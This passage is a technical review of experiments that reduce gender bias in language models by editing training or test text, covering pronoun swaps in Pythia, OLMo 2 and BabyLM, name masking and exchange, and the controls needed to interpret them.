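A lower score after an edit can have causes other than the removal of gender cues. Five controls deal with the main alternatives.

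| Control | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Retrain on the unedited text for the same number of steps | Extra training changed the bias, whatever the text |
| Repeat each condition several times | The difference is due to chance |
| Make an equally large edit unrelated to gender | Any disturbance of the text would have the same effect |
| Include test items that the edit should not affect | The model's answers shifted on every test of this kind |
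| Test general language ability | The model has become worse at language, not less biased |

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used several of these together. They used small models similar to BERT that took about 30 hours of processor time to train instead of more than 500. Adding gender-swapped sentences made their training text about 59% longer, so they trained another model on text in which they had duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. This model's bias fell only slightly, so length or repetition probably doesn't explain most of the effect of the swapped sentences. They also repeated the gender-swap training with four random seeds. However, their bias score was an average of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which can hide opposite changes in the two tests.

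Duplicating sentences is a suitable control for CDA but not for replacing pronouns, which leaves the length of the text unchanged. There, researchers could exchange an equal number of words that have nothing to do with gender, such as "this" and "that". The effect specific to gender is then

Δ(gender) = B(control edit) − B(gender edit)

If the bias gap is 20 points with unedited text, 17 after the control edit and 8 after the gender edit, the gender edit reduces the gap by 12 points. The control edit alone reduces it by 3, so only 9 of the 12 points can be attributed to gender.

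CrowS-Pairs contains items that a pronoun edit should not affect, such as 87 pairs about age, and these could serve as a comparison. If the edit moves the age score towards 50 as much as it moves the gender score, the model has probably changed in some general way. Researchers would first have to remove any age pairs that contain pronouns, and the comparison would be rough with so few pairs.

Checking language ability matters because better language models tend to score as more stereotyped. On StereoSet, the stereotype score rose from 56.4 to 58.2 to 60.1 across three sizes of GPT-2, while the language-modelling score rose from 83.6 to 85.9 to 88.3. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between ability and bias across 16 standard models. An edit that merely damages a model is therefore likely to lower its bias score. One way to allow for this is to compare the edited model with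 an earlier checkpoint of the original model that has the same language ability.

Biderman and colleagues checked ability with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. A model that has almost stopped using "he" might still do well on such a general test, so researchers also need sentences in which the gender is clear, such as "My father said ___ was late", to check that the model can still use both pronouns.

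## Retraining language models on text with changed pronouns

Thaler and colleagues found that the first OLMo model exaggerated the gender imbalances in its training text. But they compared counts from the text with the model's outputs, which cannot show how the model would have behaved if the text had been different. Three other groups have trained models on text in which they had changed gendered words. Biderman and colleagues made pronouns feminine in the text used near the end of training. Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns in the text used near the beginning, but only in documents that mentioned certain jobs. Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped sentences throughout a much smaller training text.

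### Pythia: feminine pronouns late in training

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For a 2023 gender experiment, Biderman and colleagues used four of them, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They returned each model to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of its training, then repeated the remaining training on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. The repeated part was 7% of a full run of about 300 billion tokens. They also retrained the 1.4-billion-parameter model over its last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has published a version of that model retrained on the last 21 billion tokens, and recommends it only for studying how gendered pronouns influence a model.

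On WinoBias, every retrained model chose the stereotypical pronoun less often than the original model of the same size. During retraining, the largest model went from preferring stereotypical pronouns to preferring anti-stereotypical ones. On CrowS-Pairs, retraining lowered the stereotype score at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias. The models did almost as well as before on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, so general damage to their language ability probably doesn't explain the change.

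The edit worked even though it came late in training. Biderman and colleagues used the versions of Pythia trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. That copy has only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times, and the last 93 billion tokens of training repeated earlier text. The models had therefore already been trained once on the edited documents with their original pronouns. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes a model, had also fallen to about 11% of its peak by the start of the last 7% of training. Evidently, later text can still change a bias that a model has picked up over most of its training.

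This edit changed which pronouns appeared near each job, but it also made "she" far more common and "he" far rarer in text that had nothing to do with jobs. In this experiment's version of WinoBias, the model chooses between "him" and "her" for a worker, so a general preference for "her" can affect the score.

Suppose a model's log-odds of "her" over "him" are +2 for a nurse and −2 for a mechanic. It picks the stereotypical pronoun both times and scores 1. If retraining adds 3 to both numbers, they become +5 and +1. The model now picks "her" both times and scores 0.5, which counts as no bias, although the difference between the two jobs is still 4.

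A general preference for "her" is a less convincing explanation for the largest model. Raising the preference for "her" equally for every job can't make the model associate mechanics with women more than nurses, so if the test has equal numbers of male and female answers, the score should not fall much below 0.5. To produce an anti-stereotypical score, the preference for "her" must increase more for jobs held mostly by men than for jobs held mostly by women. This could happen if, for example, 90 of 100 sentences about mechanics contain "he" but only 10 of 100 sentences about nurses do, because the edit would then change far more sentences about mechanics. But after the edit, both jobs always appear with "she", which would explain why the difference between them disappears but not why it reverses. The test may instead have more male answers than female ones, in which case a model that always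 answered "her" would score below 0.5.

The CrowS-Pairs result is ambiguous for a similar reason, because Biderman and colleagues scored whole sentences, including their gendered words.

Their explanation of the differences between model sizes is also speculative. They suggest that larger models stereotype less on WinoBias because these models can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, but stereotype more on CrowS-Pairs because they learn biased associations more robustly. They use greater capacity to explain opposite results, and they tested neither explanation.

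Biderman and colleagues trained only one copy of each model because they estimated that 25 random starts would cost about $10 million. The bias fell at all four sizes, so the overall result is probably not due to chance. Chance could still explain some of the differences between sizes, including how much the bias fell in the largest model.

### OLMo 2: pronouns in documents about certain jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit to the training text of OLMo 2, a newer family of models. They used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences, they selected those where a model followed the stereotype both times, and edited training documents that mentioned the jobs in those pairs.

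They ran separate experiments for jobs held mostly by men and jobs held mostly by women. If a document mentioned a target job such as "mechanic", they changed all its masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For jobs such as "nurse", they did the reverse. They used a program that analyses grammar to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers".

| Model | Target jobs | Training steps repeated | Target pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
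|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Mostly male | 5,500–6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | Mostly female | 5,500–6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Mostly male | 2,000–2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Mostly female | 2,000–2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained each model three times on the edited text and three times on the original text. Retraining on the edited text produced a smaller bias gap in all four experiments. The smaller model started with the larger gap, and its gap also fell further.

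This experiment controls for a general preference for one pronoun better than Pythia's does, because the model chooses between two workers rather than two pronouns. If the sentence mentions a mechanic and a clerk, learning only that "she" is common would not make the model favor either one. A smaller gap therefore suggests that the links between pronouns and particular jobs have changed.

The edit was still broader than the percentages suggest. Nadkarni and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the overall frequencies of tokens, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for texts with no tokens in common. The edit for mostly male jobs in the smaller model changed 0.6% of tokens and scored 0.021. In one of their experiments on facts, they replaced whole documents containing 8.5% of the tokens in a batch, and the score was only 0.017. The pronoun edit scored higher because pronouns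 are so common.

### How much the OLMo 2 result can support

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the models over short stretches early in training, lasting 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. They chose an early stage because the models' test performance was improving fastest then. To get enough starting points, they first trained the smaller model again from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500. They acknowledge that changing so little of the text limits what the results imply about a fully trained model.

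The researchers compared the models at the end of the edited stretch, so it is unknown whether the effect would last. A model that went on to read billions of unedited sentences might regain its old associations. Bias scores can also fluctuate during training without any edit, so a difference at one early checkpoint may not hold at the next. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) describes such changes in BERT and RoBERTa, measured by the ratio of the probabilities a model gives to male and female pronouns.

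The numbers of test pairs are also small. One changed answer moves the bias gap by 5.6 points with 18 pairs and by 1.1 points with 91. Three runs give some idea of the noise from training, but they all use the same 18 pairs, so they can't show whether other sentences would give the same result.

A more serious problem is that Nadkarni and colleagues selected only pairs that already showed the bias. Any disturbance to training will make some pairs lose the bias and others gain it, but the selected pairs can only lose it. Retraining on the original text controls for part of this effect, but editing thousands of documents probably disturbs the model more than ordinary variation between training runs does.

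Reporting the gap on all 783 pairs would help, because gains and losses due to chance should roughly cancel out. In their experiments on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues did test the items they had not targeted, and found little change.

Finally, the edit also changed pronouns that don't refer to the worker, as in this invented passage:

*The mechanic rang Mr. Hill, who said he would collect his car on Friday.*

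The edit turns it into:

*The mechanic rang Mr. Hill, who said she would collect her car on Friday.*

The new passage doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender, and it contradicts "Mr." Many edits like this would weaken the experiment, since they don't change how the text describes mechanics. They could also reduce the bias gap unintentionally, by making "she" a weaker sign that someone is a woman. The result shows that pronouns in documents that mention a job affect the model's bias, but not that the sentences describing the worker are responsible.

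### BabyLM: balanced text from the start

In 2026, Trhlik and colleagues studied models from the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered. The training text has 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Male words make up 2.07% of the text and female words 1.03%. In a reconstruction of BERT's much larger training text, the figures are 1.83% and 1.30%.

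The text is small enough that Trhlik and colleagues could edit all of it and train a model from scratch. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) made the text about 59% longer, so sentences with gendered words must have made up more than half of the original text.

The model trained on this text learned some aspects of language more slowly, but its performance eventually came close to that of the model trained on the original text. It also showed clearly less bias. The control model, trained on text with randomly duplicated sentences, lost as much performance even though its bias fell only slightly, so the extra length probably explains the loss.

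The loss of performance makes sense because Trhlik and colleagues compared all their models over the same 140,000 training steps. In that time, a model reads the original text about 20 times, but a text that is 59% longer only about 13 times, whether the extra sentences are swapped copies or plain duplicates. Both models trained on the longer texts therefore had fewer chances to learn from each sentence that appeared only once.

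The CDA model's bias and performance followed similar paths across the four random seeds. Trhlik and colleagues describe repeated runs only for the CDA text, so the variation between runs of the original and control models is less certain.

They then tried perturbation augmentation, using the rewriting model from Qian and colleagues to change the gender or race of people in the text. They split the text into pieces of 128 tokens and rewrote each piece at most once. The rewriting changed gender in 79.0% of the pieces and race in 5.9%. When changing gender, the program chose at random among man, woman and non-binary, so each accounted for about a third of the changes.

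Retraining on the rewritten text reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance over the original text. Qian and colleagues had found a similar pattern with RoBERTa, using about 800 times as much computing. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text reduced bias more because it was more varied and covered more characteristics than gender. They think performance may have improved because the rewriting gave badly written sentences better word order. If so, part of the effect has little to do with gendered words. The comparison with CDA can't separate these explanations, because the two texts differ in length, wording and how they treat race, as well as in gender.

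Another experiment by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that gendered words are not the only source of bias in this text. When they removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the total, bias fell substantially. Removing the same number of other sentences reduced performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. It is unclear how much of the fall was in gender bias, because the bias score combines StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which also cover race and religion, and the researchers don't say that they restricted either test to gender.

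### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

The main advantage of BabyLM is that it takes little compute to train. A training run takes about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), against more than 500 for BERT, and all the experiments in the study took about 700, including test runs. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took 33,500 GPU-hours, so repeating the last 7% of that training would take about 2,300. With the same compute, a researcher could train more than 70 small models and test many combinations of edits, seeds and controls.

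It is less clear whether the results carry over to larger models. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing methods for reducing bias to their small model and to BERT, then compared how bias and performance changed in each. The two models' changes had a correlation of 0.981. This figure is probably too high, because it comes from canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combinations of measurements that agree most closely. With only a few debiasing methods to compare, some of that agreement can arise by chance. A second BabyLM model, trained for many more passes over the same text, reached only 0.796.

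The small model could agree closely with BERT and still behave differently from a current chatbot, because BERT predicts hidden words, while chatbots write text one token at a time and are further trained on instructions. Trhlik and colleagues say that small models of this kind can't replace large text-writing models in such research. Their models also don't understand language well enough for more demanding tests of bias in use, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of occupational bias that WinoBias measures. They recommend using small models to find promising methods and then testing them on larger models.

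### What each design isolates

The table below compares the edits using invented numbers. The original text has 100 pronouns in documents about nurses, 100 in documents about mechanics and 300 elsewhere. Each cell gives the count of "she", then the count of "he".

| Text | Nurses | Mechanics | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 100 / 200 |
| Pythia edit | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 300 / 0 |
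| OLMo 2 edit for mostly male jobs | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 200 |
| OLMo 2 edit for mostly female jobs | 0 / 100 | 10 / 90 | 100 / 200 |
| BabyLM with CDA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 300 / 300 |

The Pythia edit removes the difference between nurses and mechanics, but only by removing "he" altogether. The experiment is best understood as a test of whether a large change in pronouns late in training can alter a model's bias.

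The OLMo 2 edits change pronouns only in documents that mention a target job, so they test the links between jobs and pronouns more directly. However, they reverse these links instead of balancing them. After the edit for mostly male jobs, mechanics are more strongly associated with "she" than nurses are. As with Pythia's one-way edit, the size of the effect therefore doesn't measure how much the original pronouns contributed to the bias.

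Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removes the link between gender and jobs while keeping both pronouns, and the BabyLM experiment applies it throughout training. This comes closest to measuring how biased the model would have been if its training text had been balanced. But CDA changes other gendered words too, so it can't show the effect of pronouns alone.

Bias fell in all the experiments, even though they used three families of models, different stages of training and different tests. Together they are more persuasive than any one of them. But the Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments lack a control like BabyLM's, such as an equally large edit to words unrelated to gender. A stronger experiment would swap pronouns in a random half of a large model's training documents, repeat the training several times, and use a test in which the model chooses between workers rather than pronouns.

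### Names stayed in the text

Neither the Pythia edit nor the OLMo 2 edit changed people's names. A sentence such as "John said he had worked as a mechanic for years" became "John said she had worked as a mechanic for years". The model could still learn to associate mechanics with men from "John" and from any remaining gendered words, such as "Mr." and "father".

These experiments cover two of the four models in the two-by-two design, the one trained on the original text and the one trained on text with changed pronouns. They don't include the two models trained on text with masked names. Suppose the bias gap is 20 points with the original text and 8 after the pronoun edit. Masking the names as well might bring the gap to 0, which would mean that names can sustain all the remaining bias, or leave it at 8, which would mean that the remaining bias must come from something else. The two measurements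 are consistent with either result.

Even the 12 points that the pronoun edit removed may be partly due to names, because putting "she" after "John" also weakens the link between "John" and men.

The BabyLM perturbation experiment changed names and pronouns together. In one example, "Catherine" became "Cameron" and "she" became "he". Bias fell more than it did with CDA, and the name changes could be part of the reason, but the experiment had no version that changed the names and kept the pronouns.

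## Separating names from gendered words in training text

To find out how much names contribute to a model's bias, researchers have to edit names as well as gendered words in its training text. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues edited both in the training text of the coreference systems they tested on WinoBias.

### Masking names before swapping words

The systems learned from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which people have marked which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In these texts, mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes such as "E1", then added a copy of the resulting text with the gendered words swapped. They paid workers to rewrite phrases to refer to the other gender, then turned the changes into swapping rules such as "Mr." to "Mrs.".

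The researchers' neural system starts with ready-made word embeddings, which carry gender associations from text other than the training text. In some versions, they also replaced these with embeddings from which a mathematical procedure had removed much of the gender information.

The table gives the bias gaps on Type 1 sentences, which require world knowledge, and on the easier Type 2 sentences, where grammar helps. The last column is the system's general coreference score on OntoNotes.

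| Version of the neural system | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names masked | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Names masked, embeddings debiased | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names masked, swapped text added | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three changes | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

On Type 1 sentences, masking names lowered the gap by 5.3 points, and adding swapped text lowered it by another 15.4. One of the published figures for the masked version must be slightly wrong, because the gap is given as 21.3 points but the two scores used to calculate it, 73.5 and 51.2, differ by 22.3.

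Masking names may have helped because a coreference system can learn from them to match genders. In "John rang Mary because he was late", the system can find the right person by choosing the name whose embedding is closer to "he". If it learns to do this with names, it may do the same with "lawyer" and "assistant", whose embeddings also lean towards one gender. Replacing names with codes such as "E1" leaves fewer examples to learn this from. The large effect of debiasing the embeddings fits this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

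On Type 2 sentences, which grammar alone can settle, masking raised the gap from 13.5 to 16.1 points. The system's score fell from 88.7 to 86.3 on sentences that fit the stereotype and from 75.2 to 70.3 on those that went against it. Perhaps the system learned grammar less well from text full of codes and so relied more on stereotypes.

The effects of swapping words and debiasing embeddings overlapped considerably. Starting from the masked version, swapping alone lowered the Type 1 gap by 15.4 points and debiasing alone lowered it by 13.4, but doing both lowered it by only 20.2. Either change alone would therefore have removed 8.6 of those 20.2 points. This overlap makes it hard to attribute the bias to the training text or to the embeddings, just as the overlap between names and gendered words makes it hard to attribute the bias to one or the other.

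Zhao and colleagues also tested an older system that relies on hand-designed clues, including a list of how often each noun phrase appears in male and female contexts in a large body of other text. Masking names lowered this system's Type 1 gap from 10.6 to 9.1 points, and adding swapped text lowered it to 7.7. Balancing the male and female counts in the list, with names masked but no swapped text, lowered it to 0.2. Most of this system's bias on these sentences therefore came from the list, which the edits to the training text did not change.

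Each version of each system has only one score, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller changes, including those from masking. Adding the swapped copy also doubled the training text, and no version was trained on two unswapped copies of the masked text, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

The gaps also overstate how much gender affects these systems on ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in OntoNotes test documents, the neural system's score dropped only from 66.4 to 65.9. Ordinary documents usually contain other clues about whom a pronoun refers to, while WinoBias sentences contain few.

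### The version without masking

Zhao and colleagues never trained a system on swapped text with the names left in, because codes make pronouns easier to swap. This leaves out one of the four models in the two-by-two design, and without it the interaction between the edits is unknown:

I = B(original) − B(words) − B(names) + B(both)
= 26.6 − B(words) − 21.3 + 5.9
= 11.2 − B(words)

B(words) is the Type 1 gap that the system would have had if the words had been swapped and the names left unmasked. The table shows what three possible values of B(words) would mean.

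| B(words), invented | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 5.3 | Masking names removes no further bias once the words are swapped |
| 11.2 | 0 | Masking removes 5.3 points whether or not the words are swapped |
| 20.0 | −8.8 | Swapping removes 6.6 points if names stay and 15.4 if they are masked |

The last case could arise if training on contradictions such as "John said she was late" made the system rely on the name instead of the pronoun.

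The later experiment by Orgad and colleagues included all four models, and the interaction was only about −0.5 points. But they used RoBERTa, which started with only a quarter of the 2018 system's gap and had already learned about names from unedited text. The result makes a large interaction in the earlier system less likely, but it cannot replace the missing measurement.

Masking can also interfere with the task. In *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction*, Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied programs that read a sentence such as "Mary Lopez married John Reed" and record that the two people are spouses. Their dataset has more than 45,000 sentences, and people annotated the 10% that form the test set. The program they tested performed differently for women and men when it extracted spouses and occupations, but not when it extracted dates or places of birth.

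Gaut and colleagues tried name masking, data augmentation and debiased embeddings, and found that these methods worsened relation extraction. They attribute this to how heavily the programs rely on surface cues. A name may be one of those cues, since the surname "Lopez" appearing in two sentences can suggest a family relationship. When an edit removes information that a program needs, a change in the program's bias is hard to interpret, because the program may be guessing more often.

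### Masking names or exchanging them

Researchers who want to balance names as well as gendered words can exchange men's and women's names instead of masking them. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Counter-GAP*, using four coreference systems built on BERT and SpanBERT, a related model. They trained each system on three versions of OntoNotes: the original text, one with swapped words and masked names, and one with swapped words and exchanged names. They exchanged names in pairs matched by frequency, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues had proposed.

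The test passages come from fiction. Each contains two men's names, two women's names and a pronoun that could refer to either of the names of its gender. Xie and colleagues made four versions of every passage:

- the original
- a version in which the two men exchange names with each other, and so do the two women
- two versions in which the men and women exchange names and the gendered words change to match

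The second version controls for the names themselves. If a system finds the right person when the name is "Alice" but not when it is "Dora", gender can't be the reason.

A system gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Inconsistency across genders is the share of male–female pairs of versions on which the answers differ in correctness, and inconsistency within genders is the same share for pairs of the same gender. The bias score is

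ΔI = I(across) − I(within)

Suppose a system is right on both versions with a male pronoun and wrong on both with a female one. The results differ in all four male–female pairs and in neither same-gender pair, so ΔI is 1 − 0 = 1. If the system is instead right on only one of the four versions, the results differ in two of the four male–female pairs and one of the two same-gender pairs, so ΔI is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This does not count as gender bias, because changing the name within the same gender was enough to cause an error.

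Comparing accuracy on male and female pronouns would miss some of what this score detects. If a system gets only the male versions of one passage right and only the female versions of another, its accuracy is 50% for each gender, but ΔI is 1 for both passages.

The table shows ΔI in percentage points over 1,002 passages.

| Model | Original text | Words swapped, names masked | Words swapped, names exchanged |
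|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 4.79 | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| BERT, larger | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| SpanBERT, smaller | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| SpanBERT, larger | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.15 |

Exchanging names produced the lowest score in all four models. With masked names, the swapped text made almost no difference to either version of SpanBERT. The gap in accuracy between male and female pronouns grew with masking in two models, from 0.50 to 2.99 points in the larger BERT and from 2.30 to 5.14 points in the smaller SpanBERT.

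The difference may arise partly because the test passages contain names. A system that learned coreference only from passages about "E1" and "E2" has to apply it to passages about Julia and Herbert, whereas a system trained with exchanged names has already seen similar text. That system also had the highest overall accuracy on these passages, although all four systems scored slightly lower on OntoNotes than with the original text. The advantage might be smaller on a test without names, such as WinoBias.

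Xie and colleagues tested whether each score differed reliably from zero, but not whether the two methods differed reliably from each other. Most differences between the methods are around one percentage point or less. The agreement across four models is better evidence than any single model's result, but the models share training text and test passages.

The experiment has no version that edits only names or only gendered words, so it can't separate their contributions. It also measures more than occupational stereotypes, because a positive ΔI means that a system follows some passages better with one gender than with the other, whether or not those passages mention a job.

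### What swapping words leaves behind

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings on three versions of a collection of news articles and of Wikipedia: the original text, text with only the gendered words swapped, and text with both gendered words and names swapped. The coreference studies by Zhao and colleagues and Xie and colleagues lack this comparison.

The figures below are WEAT effect sizes for direct bias, measured using lists of words for the arts, mathematics and the sciences. A positive figure means male words are closer than female words to mathematics or science, compared with the arts, and zero means no difference.

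| Training text | News: maths | News: science | Wikipedia: maths | Wikipedia: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Words swapped (CDA) | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Words and names swapped (CDA) | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

In the news text, swapping both names and gendered words removed far more bias than swapping the words alone, and the remaining effects were not statistically significant. In Wikipedia, swapping both reduced bias for mathematics but hardly at all for science. Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not explain why the two collections differ.

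These two tests represent gender with words such as "he" and "sister" and contain no men's or women's first names. Exchanging names therefore weakened associations between words that the exchange had not changed. This may be because words get similar embeddings if they appear near the same other words. After CDA, "he" and "she" appear equally often near "algebra". But if "John" still appears near both "he" and "algebra" more often than "Mary" does, "John" can keep the embeddings of "he" and "algebra" similar.

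A third WEAT test checks whether men's names such as "Paul" are closer to words about careers, relative to words about family, than women's names such as "Amy" are. Swapping only gendered words barely changed this bias, which went from 1.74 to 1.79 in the news text and from 1.88 to 1.87 in Wikipedia. Swapping both words and names in a random half of the news documents reduced it only to 1.45. This may be partly because the swap makes each name resemble the name it is paired with, while the test compares names that may not be paired.

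Names mattered even more for indirect bias, the tendency of stereotypically male or female words to cluster together. Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that swapping gendered words alone does not remove indirect bias, but swapping names as well reduces it considerably. Changing "he" to "she" can leave "mechanic" and "engineer" close together because both still appear near "John".

The names version of the edit also covers far more words, adding 2,500 pairs of names to the original list of 124 pairs of gendered words. To check whether the longer list alone explained the result, Hall Maudslay and colleagues gave the same 5,000 names to a method that adjusts finished embeddings instead of editing text. Cluster purity fell by 11% in the news text and 1% in Wikipedia, compared with 58% and 39% when they swapped words and names in the text, so the benefit came from changing the contexts in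 which the names appear.

The study includes no embeddings trained on text with only the names swapped, so it shows how much swapping names adds to swapping gendered words, but not how much it would achieve alone. If the two edits overlap, a longer list of gendered words might also have produced some of the improvement credited to names in the table.

Webster and colleagues found a similar limit in BERT. When they trained it on Wikipedia with gender-swapped copies, its associations with gendered nouns nearly disappeared, but those with names hardly changed. They also compared the similarity scores BERT gave when "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" were each paired with "A nurse is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between the difference in these scores and the real share of women in each job fell from 0.56 to 0.06. This test uses "man" and "woman", which were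 among the swapped words. In ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, the same method increased gendered answers for names from 3.1 to 3.7 per sentence pattern.

Swapping words appears to remove most of the bias in these models when they are tested only with gendered nouns, but little of it when they are tested with names.

### Whether one edit changes other cues

No list includes every name, so it matters whether editing some names also changes a model's treatment of others. Webster and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the text in which they changed only names beginning with A to M. They tried replacement names of random gender, of the same gender as the originals, and of the opposite gender.

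| New names for A–M | Score, names A–M | Score, names N–Z | Score, gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The row for names of the same gender serves as a control, because replacing "Maria" with "Helen" doesn't change how often women's names appear near any activity. It still lowered the score for A–M names from 3.9 to 2.5, about half the drop with random names. This part of the drop must come from the extra training or the greater variety of names in each context, neither of which balances gender.

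Compared with this control, random names lowered the score by 0.6 for N–Z names and by 0.5 for gendered nouns. If the edit weakens a more general notion of gender, an incomplete list of names could still work.

But names of the opposite gender should have worked at least as well as names of random gender. If 100 sentences about cooking all contain women's names, adding 100 copies with men's names makes the numbers equal. Adding 100 copies with names of random gender gives about 150 women's names and 50 men's, so cooking still leans female. Yet names of the opposite gender did no better than names of the same gender on A–M names and gendered nouns, and only 0.3 better on N–Z names. Webster and colleagues report one score per condition, and the score counts words that pass a threshold, so chance may explain some of this pattern. The evidence that the edit carries over to other names is therefore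 weak.

A more direct approach would be to correct one kind of cue and measure all the others. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) built training sets that could have been used for this. They took news sentences that mention any of 60 occupations and made three collections, one for "he" and "she", one for "his" and "her", and one for names. Each collection has between 6,000 and 7,000 sentences, half of them gender-swapped copies. They continued training separate copies of BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on each collection.

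Their bias score uses the probabilities that a model gives to male and female words in a blank, as in "___ dreams of being a good engineer":

MALoR = (1/M) Σⱼ | (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [P(male)ᵢⱼ / P(female)ᵢⱼ] |

There are N = 51 sentence patterns, numbered i, and M = 60 occupations, numbered j. The score averages the log ratio over the patterns for each occupation, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the occupations. An occupation contributes 1 if "he" is always twice as probable as "she" (say, for mechanics) or the reverse (say, for nurses). For names, the formula uses the average probability of 29 men's names and that of 29 women's names.

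The table gives the scores before and after training on the matching collection. The later scores are averages over five random seeds.

| Model | "He" and "she" | "His" and "her" | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1.27 → 0.08 | 2.51 → 0.36 | 1.37 → 0.44 |
| BERT, larger | 1.98 → 0.15 | 2.55 → 0.47 | 1.82 → 0.11 |

The bias scores fell sharply, but Hossain and colleagues tested each model only on the cue that its training collection was meant to correct. They did not report whether the model trained on "he" and "she" also became less biased with "his" and "her", or with names. They reported scores for three of the nine combinations of training collection and test, and could have tested the other six without further training.

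Hossain and colleagues also changed pronouns in the collection for names. In one example, "She pointed to her treasury secretary, Cynthia Geithner" is paired with "He pointed to his treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner". The fall in the score for names could come partly from balanced pronouns. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Few sentences contained both an occupation and one of the chosen names, so they copied each one with all 29 pairs of names. This gave 18,676 sentences, which implies 322 originals, and they used about a third of the copies.

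MALoR also can't distinguish a stereotype from a general preference for one gender. If "he" were twice as probable as "she" for both mechanics and nurses, the score would be 1, even though the model would treat the two jobs identically. Balanced training text reduces both kinds of preference, so a lower score doesn't show how much the stereotypes changed. The models also trained for 200 passes on sentences that mention the same 60 occupations as the test. Training other copies on the unswapped sentences would show how much the swaps contributed.

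### What the available comparisons show

The two-by-two design has four training texts. The table shows which of them each experiment on coreference, embeddings or language models used. Only Orgad and colleagues used all four.

| Study | Original | Names only | Words only | Both | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Swapping words reduced the gap after masking; the interaction is unknown |
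| Orgad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Swapping words reduced the gap with or without masking; masking did not help |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, in two ways | With words swapped, exchanging names reduced bias more than masking them |
| Hall Maudslay and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Exchanging names removed indirect bias that swapping words had left |
| Webster and colleagues, swapped words | Yes | No | Yes | No | Swapping words barely changed the associations of names |
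| Webster and colleagues, edited names | Yes | Names A–M | No | No | Editing some names may slightly change other names and gendered nouns |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Each edit lowered the score for its own cue; effects on other cues are unknown |

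## Separating names from gendered words in test text

Retraining a model for every combination of edits takes a lot of computation, which may be why only Orgad and colleagues used all four training texts. Researchers who edit test text instead can hide each cue alone or with others and run every version through the same trained model.

### Four cues in Wikipedia passages

Cao and Daumé built a test of this kind called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun). Each item is a passage from Wikipedia with a pronoun and two names, and the reader has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The two people may differ in gender, so gender often helps. The invented sentence below shows the four edits.

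| Edit | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Mrs. Helen Ward visited her brother, Peter Cole, before she opened a bakery. |
| Pronouns neutralised | Mrs. Helen Ward visited their brother, Peter Cole, before they opened a bakery. |
| Names hidden | Mrs. K. Marsh visited her brother, T. Olsen, before she opened a bakery. |
| Gendered nouns neutralised | Mrs. Helen Ward visited her sibling, Peter Cole, before she opened a bakery. |
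| Terms of address removed | Helen Ward visited her brother, Peter Cole, before she opened a bakery. |
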